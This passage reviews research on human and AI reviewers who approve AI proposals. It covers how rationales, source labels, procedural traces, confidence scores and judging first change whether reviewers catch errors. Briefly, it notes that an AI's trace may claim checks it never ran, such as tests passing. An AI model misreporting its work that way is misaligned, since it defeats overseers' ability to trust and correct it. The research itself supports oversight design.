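*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes by exposing bad reasoning, but in this study people were no more accurate with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

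*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested this in a real competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged which of 48 entries deserved a full evaluation. They worked with no AI, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions.

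Screeners with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, which depend on personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made little difference to their response when the grounds were objective, meaning they concerned measurable facts.

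A plausible reason is that the screener can check an objective claim herself. She can look for a required piece of information that the AI has marked as missing, so a paragraph of prose adds little. But nothing in the application lets her check the AI's claim that an idea isn't original enough, so a fluent argument may be the most substantial thing she has to go on. The same would apply to the cooperative's analysts, whose four decisions also had no answer to look up.

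Lane and colleagues stress that such a rationale isn't a report of how the model reached its recommendation. The model generates both the rationale and the recommendation by producing likely text, so the rationale is not independent evidence that the recommendation is right. It can still be useful if it points to something in the application that the screener can verify.

The extra 12 points may not be extra mistakes, because nobody knows which entries truly failed a subjective criterion, and a good rationale may have drawn attention to a weakness that the screener had missed. The 9-point rise in failures is ambiguous for the same reason. But that rise is still a practical concern for anyone running a competition, because an entry rejected at the first stage gets no full evaluation, so a wrong rejection is unlikely to be discovered.

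The effects were similar for experts and other screeners, but "expert" here meant an employee, financial sponsor or reviewer affiliated with MIT Solve. Such people know what the competition looks for but may not know much about health care. The result therefore isn't good evidence that expertise in the subject gives no protection, and it doesn't conflict with the studies of radiologists, in which the most experienced readers were the hardest to mislead.

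Lane and colleagues also recorded the screeners' mouse activity. People who clicked more while considering an objective recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to override it, particularly when the recommendation came with a rationale. The researchers point out that these people may have already doubted the recommendation and clicked to find reasons to reject it, so the result doesn't show that getting screeners to engage more would make them more critical.

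These results and the earlier experiments suggest that reasons and evidence affect reviewers differently. When the AI was wrong, quotations from web pages did not detectably harm the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, but the full output with its reasoning and verdict did. In the Columbia study, a convincing rationale misled medical students but not physicians. Explanations seem safest when they point to material that the reviewer can check and knows how to judge.

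### Does an "AI" label make people more careful?

The source named on a proposal is also part of its framing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review identical pieces of student work, each paired with a deliberately wrong score. They labelled each score as either a human's or an AI's, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They based their outcome measure on each expert's revised score.

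Goulas and colleagues compared an AI's score with the same score from a person. In the coin-flip trial, Herdagdelen and colleagues instead compared an agent arguing for one option with an agent arguing for the other, and no analyst worked with a human adviser. Reviewers could be warier of an AI than of a colleague and still follow the AI most of the time. The analysts might have followed a persuasive colleague even more often than they followed Claude Code.

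The proposals also differed. A score is just a number, and an education expert can read the work and judge for herself what it deserves. The analysts had to choose between two sound methods and were given a tailored argument for one of them. Suspicion of AI may be enough to make a reviewer reread an essay, but it doesn't help her answer an argument that contains no mistake.

Naming the source made little difference in two experiments described earlier, one with Schroeder and colleagues' labellers and one with physicians who received wrong advice attributed to an AI or a human expert. An "AI" label may matter more in other tasks, depending on what reviewers already think of AI in their field.

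Even where an "AI" label makes reviewers intervene more, their review isn't necessarily better. Every score in the grading experiment was wrong, so changing one was always justified. If the label simply made people readier to change scores, they would also change more of the correct ones. An experiment would have to include correct scores to distinguish this readiness from better judgement.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

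Many organisations now have a second language model review the first one's work, often giving it a description of how the first model did it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this description a procedural trace. It might list steps such as going through each requirement, comparing the sources and verifying the answer. The trace is only text that accompanies the answer, so the first model may not have taken any of these steps. A thorough-sounding trace could make the reviewing model more likely to approve bad work.

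Chen and colleagues tested five models on 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a low price. The reviewing model received the candidates, excerpts from reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the excerpts always included evidence of the error, such as a complaint about an $80 meal for two. The researchers told the reviewing model that the assistant was sometimes wrong and instructed it to check the assistant's claims against the evidence.

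The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the trace. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and some had a step for each requirement. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the most elaborate trace also included a claim that this requirement had been re-examined.

Across 4,551 judgements, the traces did not make the models miss errors. The models caught 99.3% of errors without a trace and 100% with the most detailed one, and in 98% of these catches they named the requirement the recommendation had broken. But more detailed traces led them to reject more correct work. In the most susceptible model, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. Averaged over all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a false rejection by about 44%, so the odds roughly tripled between no trace and the most detailed one. A reviewer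 that wrongly rejected 20% of correct work without a trace would reject about 43% with the most detailed trace.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift in the models' threshold, with no loss in their ability to detect errors. The figures fit that description but can't fully establish it, because the catch rate was so close to 100%. A reviewer that catches 99.3% of errors and wrongly rejects 58% of correct work has a d′, a measure of detection ability, of about 2.3. If its threshold moved until it rejected 96% of correct work, it would catch practically every error, and if its d′ also fell by half, it would still catch 99.8%. Telling these two cases apart would require errors that are harder to detect.

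The tasks were also unusually favourable to the reviewer, because the evidence against a bad recommendation was always on the screen. A coding agent may claim in its trace that tests passed when the reviewing model can't see the tests. The experiment doesn't show whether a false claim would mislead a reviewer that couldn't check it.

Part of the problem came from how the evidence was displayed. In half of the judgements, the excerpts did not say which restaurant they described, and this was a stated reason for about 60% of the false rejections in that condition. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt cut false rejections sharply, but the susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew longer. Some seem to have treated claims they couldn't confirm as false, and longer traces contain more claims to confirm.

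The effect appeared mainly in three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed. An organisation that adds detailed traces to help its AI reviewer should therefore measure false rejections with the model it uses. If the reviewer sends rejected work to a person, frequent false rejections will fill that person's queue with correct work and give her a reason to start dismissing the reviewer's objections.

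## Do confidence displays help reviewers know when to object?

A reviewer who can't check every proposal needs a way to choose which ones to check. Designers often try to help by showing how likely the AI is to be right, commonly in one of three ways. An overall accuracy figure, such as "correct in 92% of cases", describes the whole system. A case score attaches a percentage or a colour to each proposal. The third way is through wording. Readers will draw conclusions from a report that a scan "clearly shows a bleed" or "may show a bleed", even if nobody intended them to.

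Like a general warning to be careful, an overall figure is the same for every proposal, so it can move the reviewer's threshold but not her d′. A score for each case could also raise d′, because it can be lower for bad proposals than for good ones. Hedged wording could too, if the hedges appear where the errors are.

### What calibration guarantees

A confidence score is calibrated if the system is right as often as the score states. Suppose reviewers approve 100 proposals marked as 90% sure without checking them. If the score is calibrated, about 10 of those proposals will be wrong. If the system is right only 75% of the time at that score, about 25 will be wrong, and reviewers will see the same 90% on the screen. Even a calibrated score doesn't show reviewers which proposals are wrong.

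Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful either. Suppose a reviewer has time to properly check 200 of 1,000 proposals, and 100 of the 1,000 are bad. One system gives every proposal a confidence score of 90%. This is perfectly calibrated, but it gives her no reason to check one proposal before another, so her 200 checks will include about 20 of the bad ones. A second system gives 800 proposals a score of 98%, and 16 of these are bad. It gives the other 200 a score of 58%, and 84 of these are bad. This system is also calibrated, and if she checks those 200, her checks will include 84 of the 100 bad proposals.

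Conversely, a badly calibrated score can still sort well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. These shares are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician who used the scores just to decide where to start would have saved effort.

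### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a case score from a language model is to ask for one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Its scores averaged about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right. A reviewer relying on those scores would expect about 2 errors in 100 answers and get about 18, and the scores would give her little help finding them because nearly all were in the same narrow range. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was better calibrated.

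*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Choosing a model for its accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that reviewers see well-calibrated confidence scores.

A language model's internal signals often indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option before it writes anything. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these internal probabilities with three other signals across seven languages. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then its hedged wording, and last the percentage it stated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026)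 offers a possible explanation. In the models it covers, the internal pattern that tracks accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence.

Designers can therefore do better than displaying the confidence score the model writes. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence score, which was fairly well calibrated. Designers can also correct the scores against past cases with known answers, but they have to repeat this when the model or the work changes.

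Reviewers can also learn to correct for inaccurate confidence scores themselves, given enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its confidence score, and found out after each judgement whether it was. People who saw overconfident scores accepted 62% of the wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Among people who saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% failed to adapt.

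Few approval gates offer such good conditions for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and feedback was immediate. A moderator who rarely hears whether she was right is unlikely to discover, for example, that answers marked "95% sure" are correct only 80% of the time.

### Do people decide better when they see a score?

A confidence score can change people's decisions without improving them. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected its right advice more often, and their overall performance was no better. It looks like the scores raised their threshold for accepting any advice. Overconfident scores do more harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), they led people to accept more bad advice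 and gain less accuracy from the AI than calibrated scores did.

Low scores don't reliably make people more careful either. Jain and colleagues gave some workers the fact-checker's verdict with a confidence label such as "low (65%)". When the verdict was wrong on the sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, these workers did significantly worse than unaided workers. Workers who saw the verdict without the score did not do detectably worse, though this doesn't prove that the score caused the harm. Workers had already seen the verdict when they read the label, so anchoring may have outweighed the warning.

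*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 low-confidence items. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not help meaningfully when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A low confidence score may therefore be more useful for deciding when to hide the AI's answer than as a label shown with it.

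The most encouraging result comes from medicine. In their second trial, published in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of them. One group also received a nudge that combined a cue about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence rating for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

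As in the first trial, this average mixes cases with and without errors. If the gain came entirely from the three cases with errors, physicians would have gained about 15 points on each. But some of it could have come from the other three, if a reassuring colour stopped physicians from second-guessing correct advice. Only a gain on the cases with errors would show that the display helped physicians object.

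The trial also can't separate the effects of the two parts of the nudge, because the same physicians received both. The accuracy cue may have made them check every recommendation more carefully, or the colours may have shown them which cases to check. Separating the effects would take four groups (neither part, each part alone, and both). This matters to a hospital because an accuracy figure is easy to display, while colours depend on a reliable method for assigning them. If the colours came from a model's stated confidence, many wrong recommendations could look safe.

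### How people respond to weak and strong scores

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a larger experiment that shows how people's decisions change as the AI's score rises and falls. In it, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against known answers and explained this to participants. People could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after every judgement.

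An estimate is a confident proposal when it is near 0% or 100%, and barely a proposal when it is near 50%. The table compares people's accuracy with what they would have achieved if they had always followed the AI.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

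People helped a lot when the AI was unsure. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They gave these strong estimates too little weight, overriding too many correct ones for each wrong one.

They also put in less effort when the estimate was strong, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with an estimate of 50%. Often they then overruled the AI, although checking less would have been sensible if they had followed it. In a second round of the experiment, seeing the AI's estimates reduced web searches and time spent by roughly a tenth overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this barely affected the quality of what people found out for themselves, except on statements the AI rated very likely false.

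The larger problem was people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model of how people combined the two sources, giving their own evidence the right weight would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for giving the AI's estimate the right weight. By contrast, an earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found that radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight. Amateurs and professionals may therefore need different help, even if both override an AI too often.

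### Why the best design automates some cases

Agarwal and colleagues then used these results to work out which design would lead to the highest accuracy. They write V(x) for people's accuracy when the estimate they see is x. They call V a "sufficient statistic" because, if accuracy depends only on the estimate people see, a designer needs no other information about their behaviour.

The first step is to choose who decides each case. An AI acting alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The best achievable accuracy at each estimate is therefore

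max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

People should decide where V(x) is the largest of the three, which was between 33% and 69%. The AI should decide the rest.

The second step is to choose what people see in the cases they keep. A designer could show a vaguer score, hoping people would work harder, but whether this helps depends on the shape of V. If half the statements have an estimate of 24% and half 81%, people who see the exact numbers average 76% accuracy. If they saw only the overall average of 52.5% each time, their accuracy would be about 63%. V curves upwards like this across its range, so the best design shows the estimates in full. If strong scores had made people much lazier, V could have curved the other way, and hiding some scores would have been better.

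The second round tested this design against others on about 2,000 new people.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see exact estimates | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
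| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% |

Showing the estimates added 3.4 points when people decided everything, but only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, once the AI decided the confident cases. The display had helped mostly by getting people to follow strong estimates some of the time, and automation followed them more consistently. Showing three levels worked as well as showing exact percentages. This suggests that traffic-light displays could work too, although people in this experiment saw numbers rather than colours.

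With a stronger AI, the display would matter even less. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would judge 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best design would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of cases, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o. These are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o's estimates.

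This approach counts every mistake equally, so it would need changing before anyone used it to remove a safety gate. People who saw an estimate of 81% were right 79% of the time. That would fit a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 14% of its correct answers. In 100 such cases, she would catch 9 or 10 errors and reject 11 or 12 correct answers, which lowers the system's accuracy. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, she prevents far more harm than she causes. The method allows for other goals, but the cut-offs of 33% and 69% apply only when both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

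### What readers infer from an AI's prose

Many proposals have no confidence score, so the reviewer has to judge from the wording how likely they are to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. Participants read a language model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities. Participants generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

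People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right and wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Very little of the models' useful information about their own errors reached the reader.

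In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A reviewer who approves a proposal because it looks thorough may be responding mostly to its length.

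Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may contribute to this, since people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings of doubtful answers that were worded doubtfully and confident answers that were worded confidently. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But they did not answer the questions any more accurately, because they didn't know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Recognising a doubtful proposal may be enough at a gate where the reviewer can reject it or pass it to a specialist, but it isn't enough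 where she must supply the correct diagnosis herself.

Hedges are also imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express, and the ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident. The study had only seven to ten people per language, but a company that uses one set of phrases worldwide shouldn't assume that its reviewers will all understand them the same way.

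### When a high score becomes a reason not to look

Any display that draws attention to doubtful cases also draws it away from the rest. The reviewer with time for 200 checks gained a lot from the system that gave 800 proposals a confidence score of 98%, because only 16 of the 800 she skipped were bad. If that system were as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol and right only 82% of the time at that score, she would let 144 bad proposals through. She would check the other 200 just as carefully and see no sign that anything was wrong.

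A confidence display is therefore most useful where bad proposals get clearly lower scores and reviewers have the time and evidence to investigate low-scoring proposals. It is dangerous where the worst errors get high scores. For example, a coding agent that misreads an instruction may be highly confident in its proposed command, because the command would be correct if the agent's reading were right. For actions that could do serious damage, the decision to review should depend on the possible harm as well as the score.

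When reviewers skip high-scoring proposals, they don't find out how many are bad, so someone has to independently check a random sample of those proposals from time to time.

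## Does it help if reviewers judge before they see the proposal?

At most approval gates, the reviewer reads the AI's answer before forming her own. If she judges first, she records her own answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers class this as a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people think a problem through when they make a decision.

The effect of judging first also depends on what happens when the reviewer and the AI disagree. For example, there are at least four ways to have both a radiologist and an AI assess a head scan for a bleed.

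| Design | What she sees before she answers | What happens if she and the AI disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The scan and the AI's answer | She overrules the AI |
| Judging first | The scan | She sees the AI's answer and may revise her own |
| Blind comparison | The scan | Someone else compares the answers and decides |
| Both sides | The scan and the AI's best argument for each answer, with no verdict | She has no AI verdict to disagree with |

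### How far people move towards the AI

Experiments on judging first usually follow a procedure called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages: a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

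Suppose a reviewer estimates that a repair will take 10 days, the AI says 20, and she settles on 14. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4, meaning she moved 40% of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI had said 11 days and she had settled on 13, her weight of advice would be 3, even though she moved 3 days instead of 4.

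A reviewer should move further toward the AI's advice when it is right than when it is wrong, so a weight of 0.4 is neither good nor bad in itself. If she gives all advice the same weight, she isn't distinguishing good advice from bad.

For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when a person's first answer differs from the AI's. A person who was right can keep her answer or wrongly drop it, and a person who was wrong can correct her answer or wrongly keep it. If she and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. If she sees the AI's answer first, the same is true whenever she accepts it. Having reviewers judge first therefore produces better evidence about rubber-stamping, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

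### Early support for judging first

The main argument for judging first is that a reviewer who has already examined the case can compare her own judgment with the AI's answer. She also searches for evidence without knowing what the AI found, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. There is some evidence that order matters. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries of user reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when they read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion.

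Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided much-cited early support for judging first in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 crowd workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

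| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a short delay.

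*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested judging first with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of answers in the AI-first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the judging-first group.

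On the findings where the reference answers were most reliable, radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66%, against 62% with the AI first), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The differences are small and so was the group, but they look like the result of radiologists being less ready to accept the AI's advice, with no clear improvement in telling good advice from bad. Overall accuracy was 90% with judging first, 91% with the AI first, and 94% for the AI alone.

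The radiologists who judged first also made little use of the second stage. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have treated a case as closed once they had answered, when a disagreement should have been a reason to look again.

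### What happened when the AI gradually failed

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether judging first helps when an AI that had worked well stops working, which is when an approval gate most needs that help. The trial had 48 participants. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

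Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

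Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and revise. Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that block, people who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

This is reasonable evidence that judging first didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. The effect of the order changed significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037), but scores within each group varied widely, and a simple comparison of the two groups in the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09.

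Only six of the 48 people (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

The answers people gave before they saw the AI's did not get measurably worse across the blocks (p = 0.444), although with 24 people the trial could have missed a small decline. Participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts about as well as before, so the loss in accuracy came when they revised their answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every time a participant switched to the AI's answer, she replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

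Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants gave in because they lost confidence in their own judgment. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks even though their accuracy held up, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. A participant who believes that the AI is 96% accurate and keeps disagreeing with it has some reason to doubt her own hearing. If this explanation is right, judging first can backfire, because the reviewer sees each disagreement and may wrongly conclude that the mistake is hers.

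Fogliato's radiologists, by contrast, rarely gave up their first answers. They had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual work, whereas nearly half of Schlicker's participants reported no professional experience. But accounting for experience did not change Schlicker and colleagues' conclusions within their own trial, so it may not explain the difference. Experts can also abandon an answer they have committed to, as the causal-inference analysts did when their agent argued for the other side.

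Revision is also often the right response. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Among those who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Physicians' unaided first answers averaged 75% overall. Average scores reached 82% when physicians judged first and then saw the analysis, and 85% when they saw it from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer who never revised would have lost most of this benefit. However, Schlicker's participants didn't know whether their AI deserved such deference.

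### Sending disagreements to someone else

If the loss comes from revision, one response is to keep the reviewer's first answer and have a second reviewer settle any disagreement with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this, but a rough calculation can estimate its effect. Suppose that reviewers' first answers are right 75% of the time, that the second reviewer is equally accurate and judges without seeing the other answers, and that the errors of the two reviewers and the AI are independent. The final answer is then the majority vote of the three.

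| AI's accuracy | Cases where reviewer and AI disagree | Accuracy after the third person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 45% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0% | 75% | 56% |

The third person helps while the AI is mostly right, but helps little once the AI has failed completely. In the last row, reviewer and AI agree on a wrong answer in 25% of cases, and nobody rechecks those. The third person also gets some of the disagreements wrong. The result, 56%, is only slightly better than the 52% Schlicker's participants reached by revising.

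The bigger benefit may be that disagreements would rise from 30% to 75%, as the middle column shows. A hospital that counted them would have good reason to switch the AI off and investigate, even if no individual reviewer noticed the failure, and few did. With the AI off, accuracy would be the reviewers' unaided 75% instead of 56%. However, the assumption that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's is optimistic, because a faint murmur is hard for both to detect. If they fail on the same cases, they will agree on more wrong answers and the count will give less warning.

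### Lessons from double reading

Breast screening programmes in Europe have long used two readers for each mammogram. A third person or a panel often settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. In some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and in others the software hides it. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared the two arrangements using records from 1.1 million women in England.

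Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a first reader's decision to recall a woman for more tests 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Seeing the first decision thus led some second readers to recall women they would not otherwise have recalled. Centres that arbitrate only disagreements would not arbitrate those cases.

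Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96%, compared with 4.16% at other centres), with no clear difference in cancers found. But the centres had chosen for themselves whether to hide it, and even the first readers recalled fewer women at the centres that did, so other differences between centres probably explain part of the gap in recalls.

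Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of screening without arbitration, where readers found 83% of cancers with blinded double reading and 76% without blinding. Blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that adding a blinded second reader to a single reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. It also raised false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000, and somebody has to sort out the extra ones.

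Seeing an earlier opinion seems to influence reviewers most when that opinion carries authority. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service where second readers could choose to see the first reader's decision. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The researchers found no effect on the number of cancers detected, though their estimates for many pairs of readers were too imprecise to rule one out.

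Reviewers may defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or a person. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who the first reader was raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Across the experiment, they still found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it.

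Some screening studies have now compared an AI's assessments with those of human readers who hadn't seen them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two human readers assessed each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's assessment. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, a separate panel of two or three senior readers reviewed the case and saw the regions the AI had marked.

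In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres, replacing the second reader with an AI. Pairs of readers arbitrated disagreements and, at one centre, every recall. The results were no worse than with two human readers. Arbitration raised the share of healthy women who were not recalled from 88.2% to 96.8%, so it was an effective check on the AI's false alarms.

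But the arbitrating readers also rejected 93 recalls of women who had cancer or developed it later. Human readers had detected 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening. Some of these rejections were understandable, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had recorded the cancer's location. But a third reader can also reject a good proposal because the AI has found something she can't see.

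The AI should also judge each case before it sees the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but that answer was already in the text it received. In a sample of cases where the physician had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had gone first, its list matched the diagnoses that physicians reached on their own only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats the reviewer's answer gives her false reassurance and hides disagreements that a third person should see. The simplest fix is to run the AI before it receives any human answer and keep its result hidden.

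### Showing both sides

People tend to seek and favour information that supports what they already believe. This confirmation bias could undermine any design in which the reviewer learns the AI's answer before she finishes checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this. Participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

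In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions, each with two options. Everyone gave an initial answer before consulting the AI, and 55% of these answers were right, barely better than guessing. Half of the participants then read an AI-written argument for each option. All participants could question the AI freely before giving a final answer.

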